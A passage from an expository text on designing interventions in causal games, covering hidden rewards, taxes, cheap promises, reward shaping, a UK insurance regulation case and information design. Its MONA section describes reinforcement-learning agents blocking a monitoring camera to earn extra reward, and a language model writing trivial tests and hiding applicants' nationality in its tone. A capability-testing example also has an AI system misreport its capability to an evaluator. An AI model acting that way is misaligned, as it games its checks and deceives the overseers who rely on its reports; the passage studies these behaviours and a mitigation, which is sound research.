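| All-university | 7/2 | 7/2 | 7/4 + 5y/2, with y at most 3/5 | 17/4 |

The worker never does worse when the firm knows of the change than when it doesn't. Even so, the public lottery lowers the worker's payoff from 5 to 17/4 if they start in a no-university equilibrium, and raises it if they start in either of the other equilibria.

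The public columns have a single value because the government has fixed the worker's behaviour and left the firm with an easy choice. A public change that leaves both agents free to choose, such as a new payoff, can easily produce a game with several equilibria.

### When only some agents know

Designers often cannot tell every agent about a change, or prefer not to. Mishra and colleagues define a change as visible to an agent if the agent has the chance to adapt its policy to it. In their example, a worker has another job offer that the firm doesn't know about, and the firm has new hiring quotas that it hasn't disclosed to the worker. Each agent responds only to the change it knows about, so the combined intervention is partly visible.

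Their Theorem 2 covers every such case. For any collection of changes, and whichever part of it each agent knows about, there is a sequence of sets of basic operations, P₀, P₁, …, P_m, with the following property. For each agent i, there is a stage j such that applying P₀ through P_j produces exactly the game that i sees when choosing.

The proof builds the sequence by doing and undoing. For the worker and the firm, it goes as follows:

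1. Make any changes that both know about.
2. Add the worker's other job offer. The game is now as the worker sees it.
3. Remove the offer and add the firm's quotas. The game is now as the firm sees it.

With more agents, the designer repeats the last step, undoing one agent's changes before making the next agent's. The designer can always undo the changes because every basic operation has an inverse that restores the old table, arrows or rationality relation.

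The theorem guarantees that the sequence includes the agents' views, but not that it ends with the real game. In this construction, the sequence ends with the firm's view, which leaves out the real job offer, so the designer needs a fourth step to put the offer back after both agents have chosen.

Algorithm 1 turns the sequence into a prediction. It assigns each agent to a group according to the stage at which the game matches that agent's view. Its intended procedure is:

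1. Make the changes for the current stage.
2. Find the rational outcomes of the resulting game, such as its Nash equilibria, and draw one of them uniformly at random.
3. Fix the policies of this stage's group as they are in that outcome. Agents in later groups remain free.
4. Go on to the next stage. After the last one, compute the probabilities in the final game and answer the designer's question.

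If a change sets an agent's decision or decision rule, that agent no longer chooses. The procedure gives the pre-policy prediction when every agent sees every change, and the post-policy prediction when no agent sees any. It always finishes if the rationality assumption guarantees an outcome, as best response does in the hiring game. But the computation is intractable in general, and Mishra and colleagues expect it to be practical only for games with few agents, few actions and sparsely connected diagrams.

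### A reward that only Alice hears of

Mishra and colleagues illustrate partial visibility with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two prisoners, Alice and Bob, each choose whether to cooperate with the other or defect. A player's payoff is their years in jail with a minus sign, and Alice's payoff is listed first.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | −1, −1 | −5, 0 |
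| Alice defects | 0, −5 | −2, −2 |

Defecting is better for each prisoner whatever the other does, so both defect and their total payoff is −4. The designer wants to make this total as low as possible.

One way is to make mutual defection worse. If each prisoner served 3 years for it, the total would be −6, and both would still defect because a prisoner who cooperates with a defector serves 5. The designer could push the total almost to −10 this way. It makes no difference who knows of the change, since neither prisoner would respond to it.

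Partial visibility allows a less obvious method, which is to offer a reward. The designer tells Alice, but not Bob, that both will go free if both cooperate. In the game that Alice sees, mutual cooperation gives each prisoner 0. Neither can gain by defecting, since that also gives 0, so mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium alongside mutual defection. Mishra and colleagues assume that Alice is equally likely to follow either. Bob sees the original game and defects. The expected total is therefore

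½(−5 + 0) + ½(−2 − 2) = −4.5.

By adding a reward worth 2 in total to the game, the designer has lowered the expected total by 0.5. Bob never cooperates, so the prisoners never earn the reward and the designer never has to provide it.

The designer can arrange this in two ways. With a hidden reward, the designer actually changes the payoffs but doesn't tell Bob. With a false promise, the designer tells Alice of the change and reverses it before Bob chooses. Mishra and colleagues get −4.5 for both methods. The prisoners also behave the same way under each, and their sentences would differ between the methods only if both prisoners cooperated.

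Mishra and colleagues analyse a single play, but the two arrangements have different drawbacks if the designer deals with the same prisoners again, even leaving aside the reasons to cooperate that repetition can create. Under the hidden reward, if Alice cooperates and gets five years, she learns that Bob defected. The designer didn't lie to her, but she has reason to suspect that Bob never heard of the reward. Next time she will want proof that he has, so the designer can no longer speak to her alone and rely on her to assume that everyone knows.

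The false promise also has that drawback, and if Alice discovers the lie, she would doubt later rewards too, even real ones. Playing the game won't expose the lie as long as Bob defects, because only mutual cooperation would reveal that nobody goes free, but Alice might still learn of it another way, for instance from her lawyer.

Even slight doubt ruins the scheme. Let r be Alice's probability that the reward is real, and suppose she is certain that Bob will cooperate. Cooperating gives her −(1 − r) on average and defecting gives her 0, so she defects unless r = 1. To allow for doubt, the designer has to promise more. If mutual cooperation paid each prisoner s instead of 0, Alice would be willing to cooperate when rs − (1 − r) ≥ 0, or r ≥ 1/(1 + s). A promise of s = 1 works if she thinks the reward is at least 50% likely to be real, and a designer with a worse reputation has to promise a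 larger reward.

Alice's doubt about Bob has the same effect. If he cooperates with probability c, Alice expects −5(1 − c) from cooperating and −2(1 − c) from defecting, so she defects unless she is certain that he will cooperate. Assuming that she has an even chance of cooperating therefore favours the designer.

### Checking the algorithm

The procedure described above makes each stage's changes before the agents in that stage's group choose, as Theorem 2 requires. The printed algorithm has these steps in the reverse order. If we follow it literally in the false promise example, Alice chooses before she hears of the reward, so she defects and the total is −4. In the intended order, Alice chooses in the game with the reward, Bob then chooses in the game without it, and the total is −4.5, as Mishra and colleagues calculate.

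The hidden reward still fails after this correction. In the sequence that Mishra and colleagues give, Bob chooses first, in the original game, and the algorithm fixes his rule at "defect". The reward is then added, and the algorithm looks for equilibria of the new game with Bob's rule fixed. Since Bob is certain to defect, Alice's best response is to defect too, so the total is −4.

A different sequence gives −4.5 for the same hidden reward. The designer introduces the reward, lets Alice choose, removes it, lets Bob choose, and then puts it back. Alice and Bob see the same things as in the earlier sequence, and the final game is the same. Theorem 2 permits both sequences, so the algorithm's answer can depend on which one the designer uses, even though that choice was not supposed to affect it.

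The algorithm has no separate way to represent what agents believe about one another. An agent who chooses early solves the game as if everyone still to choose saw the same game, while an agent who chooses late responds to the actual policies of those who chose earlier, even if nothing has revealed those policies. If Alice goes first, she assumes that Bob has heard of the reward, but if she goes second, she knows that he will defect. The designer may know which of these descriptions fits Alice, but has to express it through the order of the stages.

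Drawing an equilibrium uniformly at random causes a different problem. It makes sense for Alice's two equilibria, but the hiring game has infinitely many, so "uniformly" has no single meaning. Under the secret forced-university policy, we could give each of the three kinds of equilibrium a probability of 1/3 and then draw q uniformly. The worker's average payoff is then (1 + 7/2 + 7/2)/3 = 8/3. We could instead spread the probability evenly over the hiring rules themselves. The no-university equilibria occupy an interval of length 1 and the all-university ones an interval of length 3/5, while the mixed equilibrium is a single point and gets probability zero. The average is then 5/8 · 1 + 3/8 · 7/2 = 31/16. Neither the payoffs nor the diagram gives a reason to prefer one method over the other.

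A single draw also cannot show that something holds in every equilibrium, which a designer with a strict goal needs to know. The designer can instead follow every equilibrium through the stages and report all the results, without assigning them probabilities. This gives the whole range from −3/2 to 7/2 for the secret forced-university policy, and −5 and −4 for Alice and Bob.

### Beliefs about beliefs

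Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, model what agents believe about one another in multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs). They describe a situation with a set of subjective models, each containing a game and, for each agent, a probability distribution over the models in the set. Because the models refer to one another, a small set can express an endless chain of beliefs.

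Two models are enough to describe the false promise, without any ordering of stages. In the true model there is no reward, Bob is certain of the true model, and Alice is certain of the promised one. In the promised model there is a reward, and both prisoners are certain of the promised model. Alice therefore believes that Bob expects the reward, that he believes she expects it, and so on. To describe an Alice who knows that Bob hasn't heard of the promise, the designer changes her beliefs about Bob's beliefs, again without ordering stages. She then predicts that he will defect, and defects herself.

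The economist John Harsanyi's standard treatment of such games assumes that all agents start from one common prior, and that their beliefs differ only because they have received different information. That assumption fails here because Alice is certain of the promised model in both cases. A common prior that yields her beliefs must give the true model probability zero, so Bob could never have come to believe in it. Foxabbott and colleagues drop the assumption and prove that a Nash equilibrium still exists when the set of models and the games in it are finite and agents remember their own past actions and observations.

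They argue, however, that Nash equilibrium is a poor prediction in this setting, and show why with an example about testing an AI system. The system's capability is high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The system reports its capability, and a human evaluator decides whether to deploy it. The system gets 1 if deployed and −1 if not. The human sees the true capability and is testing for honesty, so the human gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for a dishonest one and 0 for not deploying. The system mistakenly believes that the human sees only the report and wants to avoid deploying a highly capable system. It also believes that the human shares this view of the game.

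A Nash equilibrium must specify what the human would do in the game the system imagines. Because the human gives that game probability zero, any behaviour there counts as a best response, even deploying at random. So in one equilibrium, the system always reports low capability while expecting the human to deploy at random. The system has no reason to expect this, since a rational human in the imagined game would deploy a system that always reported low capability. Nash equilibrium still allows it, because each agent must respond well to the others' policies but need not expect the others to be rational.

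Foxabbott and colleagues propose a recursive best response instead. They cut off the chain of beliefs at a finite depth and assume a policy for the other agents at the bottom, which leaves a decision problem for one agent. They solve this problem, insert the solution as that agent's policy one level up, and repeat until they reach the real game. In the example, they suppose that the system thinks the human expects honest reports. The human in the system's imagined game would then deploy it exactly when the report is "low", so the system always reports low capability. The real human foresees this, checks the report against the true capability, and deploys the system only when that capability is low.

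A designer who uses this method has to choose the depth and the policy at the bottom, and the prediction can depend on both. For example, if Alice thinks that Bob has heard of the reward and expects her to defect, then she expects him to defect, and defects too. If she thinks he expects her to cooperate, then she thinks he expects 0 from either action, and the method doesn't determine which he would choose. So instead of choosing among equilibria, the designer has to choose an assumption about beliefs and a rule for breaking ties.

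Foxabbott and colleagues also require agents to be "open-minded". For every situation an agent could face in a model, the agent must give some probability to a model in which that situation can arise. This excludes complete surprises, such as when a firm is sure it will never see applicants' education and then receives their degree certificates. Each subjective game has its own diagram, but no single diagram covers the whole structure of beliefs. The designer can run the relevance test within each game, but the test does not show how a change in what Alice believes about Bob's beliefs would affect her choice. To predict that, the designer has to find out what she believes and solve the levels one by one.

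## Changing what agents are paid

A tax or a reward changes the table that converts events into an agent's payoff. In a causal game, the parameters of that table are the mechanism Θ_U of the agent's utility variable U, so Mishra and colleagues write a tax as do(Θ_U = θ*), where θ* contains the new payoffs. An arrow runs from each agent's Θ_U to that agent's decision rule, so a tax that the designer announces before the agents choose can change their behaviour. If the designer imposes the same tax after they have chosen, it changes only their payoffs.

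Some payments also change the diagram. In the hiring game, the firm's payoff depends on temperament and hiring but not on education. A bonus for hiring graduates would add an arrow from education to the firm's payoff, so the designer would have to rerun the relevance test.

### A tax on defection

Suppose that each prisoner in the Prisoner's Dilemma pays a tax t for defecting, in the same units as the jail terms.

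| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | −1, −1 | −5, −t |
| Alice defects | −t, −5 | −2 − t, −2 − t |

If Bob cooperates, Alice gets −1 from cooperating and −t from defecting, so she prefers to cooperate when t is above 1. If Bob defects, she gets −5 from cooperating and −2 − t from defecting, so she prefers to cooperate when t is above 3. The same thresholds apply to Bob.

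| Tax | Equilibria in which nobody randomises |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Mutual defection |
| Between 1 and 3 | Mutual cooperation and mutual defection |
| Above 3 | Mutual cooperation |

In the middle range, each prisoner's best choice depends on the probability c that the other will cooperate. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when c ≥ (3 − t)/2. With a tax of 1.2, Alice has to be at least 90% sure that Bob will cooperate, and with a tax of 2.8 only 10% sure. A moderate tax can also do harm, because the prisoners may go on defecting. If they do so when t = 2, their total payoff is −8, compared with −4 without the tax.

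Timing matters most when the tax is high. If the designer announces a tax of 4 in advance, both prisoners cooperate, their total payoff is −2, and nobody pays the tax. If the designer instead imposes it after they have chosen, both have already defected, their total payoff is −12, and the designer collects 8.

In the hiring game, charging a fee for university can create an equilibrium in which degrees perfectly separate hard workers from lazy ones, which no equilibrium of the original game does. With a fee of 3.5, university costs a hard worker 4.5 and a lazy one 5.5, while a job is worth 5. In the new equilibrium, hard workers go to university, lazy ones don't, and the firm hires graduates and nobody else. The firm's average payoff rises from 1/2 to 3/2, but the worker's falls to 1/4. Even if we count the fees as income for the government, the three parties together get 3.5, less than the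 worker and the firm got in any of the original equilibria. The equilibria in which nobody goes to university also remain, so the fee may have no effect.

### The cheapest promise

Many designers cannot tax agents. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) studies an outsider who cannot change the rules, forbid any action or take money from anyone. The outsider can only promise payments that depend on what the agents do, and needs the agents to believe the promises. The outsider aims to get the desired behaviour as cheaply as possible.

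They assume very little about the agents. One strategy dominates another if it never does worse and sometimes does better, and agents simply avoid dominated strategies. Let Vᵢ(x) ≥ 0 be the payment promised to agent i if the agents play the profile x. The promises are a k-implementation of a set of desired profiles if two conditions hold once the promises are added to the payoffs:

- Every profile that the agents could play without using a dominated strategy is in the desired set.
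- In each of those profiles, the outsider pays at most k in total.

The outsider pays only for outcomes that occur, so a promise about an outcome the agents avoid costs nothing. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's opening example, two users each choose a fast or a slow service provider. A user alone on the fast one gets 6, and a user alone on the slow one gets 4. If they share a provider, each gets half as much, 3 or 2. The outsider wants them to split up, and promises the first user 10 if both choose the fast provider and the second user 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast provider is now better for the first user whatever the second does (13 against 4, or 6 against 2), and the slow one is better for the second user whatever the first does (4 against 3, or 12 against 6). The first user therefore chooses the fast provider, the second chooses the slow one, and the outsider pays nothing.

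Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not free. Suppose that one unit of money makes up for one year in jail. A prisoner whose partner cooperates gets −1 from cooperating and 0 from defecting, so the outsider has to promise each of them at least 1 for mutual cooperation. A prisoner whose partner defects gets −5 from cooperating and −2 from defecting, so a lone cooperator needs at least 3, and a little more to make cooperation strictly better in one of the two cases. With promises of 1 and 4, the game becomes:

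| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Alice defects | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Cooperation now dominates defection for both prisoners. The outsider pays each of them 1, for a total of 2, and never has to pay the 4. No cheaper scheme works, because a prisoner promised less than 1 for mutual cooperation would do better by defecting against a cooperator. If the reward for cooperating didn't depend on what the other prisoner does, it would need to be at least 3 each and would cost at least 6 in total.

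Monderer and Tennenholtz's general formula for the price of a profile z is

k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓᵢ [Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(z)],

which adds up the most that each agent could gain by departing from z alone. The price is zero exactly when z is a Nash equilibrium. A designer who can both tax and promise can use this fact. With a tax of 2 on defection, mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, although mutual defection is too. Promising 2 to a lone cooperator makes cooperation dominant, and nobody pays either the tax or the promise.

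A similar promise works in the hiring game. Suppose the government guarantees 4.5 to any non-graduate whom the firm rejects. Workers who skip university then get at least 4.5, and workers who go get at most 4, so nobody goes. The firm meets only non-graduates, half of them hard-working, and hires them all. Nobody claims the guarantee, and the only equilibria left are the no-university ones, which are the best for the worker. This argument assumes slightly more than Monderer and Tennenholtz do, namely that the firm expects workers to avoid dominated strategies.

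Monderer and Tennenholtz show that zero-cost promises of this kind are not available in general when agents have private information, as the worker does. They also prove that finding the cheapest promises for a whole set of acceptable outcomes is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large games. Agents who make mistakes can also trigger promises that were supposed to cost nothing. If each prisoner defected by accident one time in twenty, the outsider would expect to pay about 2.2 instead of 2.

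### Payments that leave the equilibria alone

Sometimes a designer wants to add rewards without changing which behaviour is best for the agents. This is common in reinforcement learning, where a software agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, the agent may take a very long time to find it, so engineers add smaller rewards along the way. Badly chosen rewards can change what the agent learns to do. For example, a robot that gets a point for each step towards its goal, and loses nothing for stepping back, can collect points forever by walking back and forth.

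Potential-based reward shaping avoids this problem. The designer gives every state s of the environment a number ψ(s), called its potential, and for each move from s to s′ adds the reward

F(s, s′) = γψ(s′) − ψ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the value now of a reward of 1 one step later. When we add up these rewards with discounting, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and all of them cancel except the first and the last. If the potential is zero wherever the task can end, the total is −ψ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. No policy can change this total, so it cannot make one policy better than another. The robot now loses on the way back what it gained on the way forward.

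Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the single-agent guarantee to several agents by showing that the shaped game has the same Nash equilibria as the original. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) also proves a converse, that if the added reward is not potential-based, there may be an environment in which it changes the equilibria. The tax on defection is an example of such a reward, since a prisoner who defects pays it and never gets it back.

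Shaping can still affect which equilibrium learning agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko note in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that it can improve the agents' final joint policy as well as speed up learning. Recent work such as *MARS-RA* (2026) still relies on the guarantee. *MARS-RA* estimates how much each team member contributed to a result and turns the estimates into potentials. The estimates change during training, so the potentials depend on time as well as on the state.

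### Rewards that ignore later steps

Potential-based shaping cannot help a designer whose original reward encourages bad behaviour, because it preserves that behaviour too. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) instead changes what the agent is trained to maximise, to address multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps that together earn a high reward in a way the designer would not want.

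One of their examples is a small grid world with two boxes and a hole. The agent gets 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the task when it detects a box going in, so the intended behaviour earns a little under 1. But the agent can earn a little under 2 by first pushing a box in front of the camera and then putting both boxes in the hole. Blocking the camera earns nothing by itself, so it is worth doing only for the rewards that follow.

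An ordinary reinforcement learner chooses each action to maximise the immediate reward plus all expected later rewards. Under MONA, it maximises only

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can therefore still learn to take steps that pay off only in the long run, provided that the overseer can see their value. Farquhar and colleagues prove a result about this with causal influence diagrams, the single-agent form of causal games. At each step, an ordinary learner can gain by controlling the current and all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent can gain only by controlling the current state, the current reward and the current approval.

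The experiments agree with the theorem. In the grid world, agents that looked far enough ahead blocked the camera, and the MONA agent did not. This is mostly a check of the mathematics, since the program computed the best policy directly. Two other experiments trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google.

In one experiment, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for writing correct tests, but not for covering the problem well. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, scored highly on them, and did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but better on the separate ones. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times. They had to tell the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, because it was otherwise too good at the task to show much improvement.

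In the other experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The data were rigged so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

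The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the hidden hints came back, because a hint that helped the copy now earned approval. MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks, such as code that looks up the expected answers. It gives up good strategies that the overseer cannot recognise in advance, which is partly why Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for current systems.

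### A regulator and an insurance market

Hammond and colleagues apply causal games to a policy question about the UK home insurance market. Insurers attracted new customers with low prices and charged more at renewal. The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, proposed to ban insurers from charging new and existing customers different prices. It expected fewer customers to switch, switchers to pay more, renewers to pay less, and customers to be better off on average.

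The game has three agents, two firms and a customer. The customer already has a policy with one of the firms, and both firms know which. The firms quote prices at the same time, and the customer then renews, switches or leaves the market. Each firm maximises its profit. A savvy customer can switch at a cost of £38, while an inert one never switches, and the firms cannot tell which is which. Most of the other numbers come from data for 2013–18:

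- Supplying a policy costs a firm £206, the average revenue of £231 minus the average profit of £25.
- A customer values a policy at £296.
- 72% of customers are savvy.
- 60% of customers start with the first firm, a share that Hammond and colleagues chose for the analysis.

The firms learn of the ban before they set prices, so it is a pre-policy intervention. It stops each firm's price from depending on whose customer it is quoting for, which changes the firms' decision rules and not their payoffs. A second proposal adds a change to a utility variable by reducing the customer's switching cost to zero. Hammond and colleagues report these results, assuming that agents don't randomise and that their choices remain sensible when others make rare mistakes:

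| | No intervention | Ban | Ban and free switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price for new customers | £206 | £288 at the first firm, £250 at the second | £224 |
| Price for renewing customers | £244 | £288 at the first firm, £250 at the second | £224 |
| Customer's average gain | £52 | £23.20 | £72 |

(The paper prints 23.12 for the ban, but its prices give 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 46 = 23.2.) Savvy customers are indifferent about switching in several cases, so the share who switch differs between equilibria. It is 0%, 28.8%, 43.2% or 72% before the ban and 0% or 43.2% after it. The unweighted average across equilibria falls from 36% to 21.6%, as the regulator expected. Switchers also pay more, £250 instead of £206. But renewers pay more too, and customers are worse off on average. Hammond and colleagues explain that firms earn more by charging high prices to customers who stay than by attracting new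 ones with low prices. Customers gain only when switching is also free.

However, the reported prices are not an equilibrium. After the ban, the first firm's savvy customers are indifferent between renewing at £288 and switching at £250 plus £38. If they stay, the second firm earns 0.4 × 44 = 17.6 per customer in the market, but could earn 0.4 × 89 = 35.6 by charging its own customers £295. If they switch, the first firm earns 0.6 × 0.28 × 82 = 13.8, but could earn 0.6 × 81 = 48.6 by charging £287 and keeping them. One firm can therefore always gain by changing its price. No other pair of prices is stable under the ban either, so the firms would have to randomise their prices.

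The other two cases have similar problems. With free switching and both prices at £224, at least one firm would gain by charging £223 and taking every savvy customer. Before the ban, a firm would rather charge £243 than lose its savvy customers at £244, so nobody would switch. The case study shows how to express a regulator's expectations as questions about a causal game, but its numbers are not reliable predictions even for its simplified market.

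### Taxes on learning agents

When a game is too large to solve by hand, a designer can simulate agents who learn to respond to a tax. Income tax is the usual test case because economists already have a benchmark, Emmanuel Saez's formula for the marginal tax rate at income z:

T′(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + a(z)e).

Here G reflects how much weight society gives to people at different incomes, a describes the shape of the income distribution, and e, the elasticity, measures how strongly people's income responds to the tax rate. With G = 0.5 and a = 2, the formula gives a rate of 50% if e is 0.25 and 33% if e is 0.5. But e can change when the tax does, so an estimate made under the old tax may not hold under the new one, a problem known as the Lucas critique.

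The AI Economist, a series of papers that began in 2020, used reinforcement learning to train both the workers and the tax planner. Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, credit it with welfare gains over fixed tax schedules. Their version replaces the trained agents with a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, that adapts by reading a record of past results. In the main experiments, 100 workers each have a personal description and a skill level drawn from US census data. Each worker chooses their hours and earns skill times hours. A planner adjusts seven tax rates once per simulated tax year, and every worker receives an equal share of the revenue. The planner tries to maximise the sum of the workers' utilities, each divided by the worker's income so that poorer workers count for more.

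How well the planner did depended on how long the workers had to adapt:

| Steps per tax year | Share of the best achievable welfare |
|---|---|
| 8 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 90.0% |

The workers took about 120 steps to settle after a tax change. If the tax year is short, the planner evaluates a new tax while the workers are still partly following their old habits. A long tax year lets it observe the tax's full effect, which it needs to choose well.

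Compared with actual US federal rates, the planner's schedule raised welfare by 93% and a Saez-style schedule raised it by 114%. In the detailed comparisons, the Saez schedule does better with both seven tax brackets and three, although the abstract claims an improvement over Saez. Karten and colleagues found the Saez schedule by searching from the planner's own solution, so it is not an independent benchmark. *TaxAgent* (2025), another tax planner built on a language model, reports more equality without much loss of productivity. Results like these depend on whether a language model responds to taxes as people do, which the simulations do not test.

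Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect the planner, which made the choice of tax part of the game. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility.

In the seven-bracket experiment, a tax can affect workers in two ways. It takes their money, and it can also lower their utility by making them dissatisfied, for example if an entrepreneur thinks high taxes punish success. Karten and colleagues deliberately included the second effect in their model, but it matters for payments in general because designers often don't know that such an effect exists.

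### When a payment changes more than the payoff

The best-known example of such a hidden route comes from day-care centres in Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted late parents for four weeks, then imposed a fine for lateness for twelve. The number of late parents rose significantly and did not fall again after the fine ended. The usual prediction is that a penalty which changes nothing else will reduce the behaviour it punishes.

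Suppose, for example, that a parent values arriving late at 15, but guilt about keeping a teacher waiting lowers the parent's payoff by 20. The parent arrives on time. A fine of 10 would deter lateness further if the guilt remained, but the guilt may disappear if the parent now thinks of the fine as the price of extra care. Only the fine of 10 then counts against being late, so the parent arrives late. A fine above 15 would deter lateness even without the guilt.

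This is a serious objection to treating a fine as a change to Θ_U alone. The designer meant to change one number in the parent's payoff table and changed another by accident. Every prediction in the tax example depended on the rest of the table staying the same.

A defender of causal games can reply that the framework allows for the extra effect, as long as the designer foresees it. For example, the designer could make guilt a variable that depends on whether a fine is in force, with an arrow to the parent's payoff. Alternatively, the fine may change what parents know, as Gneezy and Rustichini suggest. Parents may be unsure how seriously the centre takes lateness, and infer from a small fine that nothing worse will happen. In that case, the centre is a player whose choice of fine reveals information, and the diagram needs an information link from the fine to the parents' decision.

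These models make different predictions about removing the fine. If guilt depends only on whether a fine is in force, guilt and punctuality should both return when the fine is removed. If parents have learned how mild the centre's response is, they will still know this without the fine and should keep arriving late. Parents did keep arriving late after the fine was removed, which fits the second model better, although it would also fit a lasting loss of guilt. Either way, restoring the old payoff table did not restore the old behaviour, and the centres found this out only by trying the fine.

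## Adding or cutting information

The day-care fine may have affected parents' behaviour mainly by giving them information. A designer can use information deliberately by changing what an agent observes without changing any payoffs. In a causal game, the designer does this by adding or cutting an information link, which is an arrow into a decision variable.

Adding an information link lets an agent choose from a larger set of policies. The agent can still use every policy it had before, because it can ignore what it sees. Cutting a link shrinks the set. For example, a firm that sees education can treat graduates and non-graduates differently, but it can also act like a firm that doesn't see education by hiring both with the same probability.

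The set of equilibria doesn't always grow when an agent gains policies or shrink when it loses them. An agent with more policies has more ways to gain by deviating from a profile, so an old equilibrium can fail. When the designer cuts a link, equilibria in which the agent used the information disappear, and those in which it ignored the information survive. New equilibria can also appear, because the agent can no longer make a deviation that used to be profitable.

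### Two changes to the hiring game

If the government stops the firm from seeing education and the worker knows this, nobody goes to university, because a degree that the firm cannot see isn't worth its cost. The firm then hires everyone, as in the original no-university equilibria. This is the only equilibrium, and in it the worker gets 5 and the firm gets 1/2.

Hiding education therefore removes the outcomes that were worse for the worker without lowering the firm's average payoff, which was 1/2 in every original equilibrium.

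The effect of hiding education depends on the share of workers who are hard-working. If only a quarter were, a firm that could not see education would reject everyone, and the worker would get 0. If the firm could see education, then in one equilibrium all the hard workers and two thirds of the lazy ones would go to university, and the firm would hire graduates with probability 2/5. Hard workers would then get 1 and lazy ones 0, for an average of 1/4. So hiding education can hurt the worker when the firm expects most applicants to be lazy.

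With even odds again, the designer can let the firm see temperament as well as education. The firm gains 4 by hiring a hard worker instead of rejecting them, and loses 2 by hiring a lazy one. If it always hires hard workers and rejects lazy ones, whatever their education, a degree makes no difference and nobody gets one. Hard workers get 5 and lazy ones get 0, so the worker averages 5/2 and the firm 3/2. This is the game's subgame-perfect result, meaning the firm's rule is its best choice even in situations that never arise.

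There are other Nash equilibria. In one, the firm's rule is to hire hard-working graduates and reject hard-working non-graduates. Hard workers then go to university and get 4, and lazy workers stay away and get 0. The firm never meets a hard-working non-graduate, so it never has to carry out its threat to reject one, and its rule is a best response. The worker averages 2 and the firm still gets 3/2. But if a hard worker applied without a degree, the firm would lose 4 by rejecting them.

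The government can remove these equilibria by both revealing temperament and hiding education, because the firm can then no longer treat graduates and non-graduates differently.

| What the firm sees | Worker's payoff | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 1/2 |
| Education | 5, 4 or 7/2 | 1/2 |
| Temperament and education | 5/2, or 2 with the threat | 3/2 |
| Temperament | 5/2 | 3/2 |

The last two rows show that a link can matter even if the agent has no use for it. A firm that already knows an applicant's temperament learns nothing relevant to its payoff from the applicant's education. Hammond and colleagues note that one can often drop such ignorable information before solving a game for an equilibrium. Here, doing so finds the sensible equilibrium but misses those that involve threats. A designer who needs a guarantee about every Nash equilibrium should either keep the link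 in the model or cut it in the real world.

### Why information can hurt

More information never hurts an agent who is alone. Suppose an agent chooses an action a, its payoff u depends on a and an unknown state, and it observes a signal s first. Then

Σ P(s) · maxₐ E[u | a, s] ≥ maxₐ E[u | a],

where the sum runs over signals. The left side lets the agent choose a different action for each signal, and the right side makes it choose one action for all of them. Since the agent can always repeat the same action, the left side is at least as large.

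David Blackwell proved a sharper result in the 1950s. With finitely many states and signals, one signal is at least as good as another in every single-agent problem exactly when the second is a garbling of the first, meaning that someone could produce the second by adding random noise to the first. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2021) extends Blackwell's theorem.

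In a game, the argument fails because the other agents may change their policies when they know that an agent is informed. The informed agent can ignore what it sees, but it may not be able to convince the others that it will.

Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel illustrate this with a card game they credit to Bassan and colleagues. Someone draws a card that is red or black with equal probability. Player 1 guesses the color aloud, and then Player 2 guesses. If the guesses match, each player gets $2, right or wrong. If they differ, the player who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing.

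Letting both players see the card makes them both worse off. If neither has seen it, Player 2 names the opposite colour to Player 1, and each gets $3 on average. If both have seen it, both name the true colour and get $2. They can't get back to the better outcome by ignoring the card, because each would get less by naming the wrong colour.

The other cases show that seeing the card hurts Player 1 only if Player 2 knows about it. If Player 2 knows that only Player 1 sees the card, Player 2 treats the announcement as evidence and copies it, so both get $2. If Player 1 peeks in secret, Player 2 still contradicts the announcement, so Player 1 names the true colour and gets $6 every time.

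| Who sees the card | Player 1 expects | Player 2 expects |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $3 | $3 |
| Both | $2 | $2 |
| Player 1, and Player 2 knows | $2 | $2 |
| Player 1, in secret | $6 | $0 |
| Player 2 | $1 | $4 |

Player 1 would therefore give up some payoff to see the card in secret or to avoid seeing it in public. A designer who adds an information link has to decide whether the observation will be secret or public.

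Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, argues that when a player seems to be harmed by extra information, the information itself is not the cause. Such claims usually compare equilibria of two different games, one with the information and one without. He argues that both cases should be parts of one larger game, and proves that in this larger game a player who alone receives finer information cannot be worse off at equilibrium.

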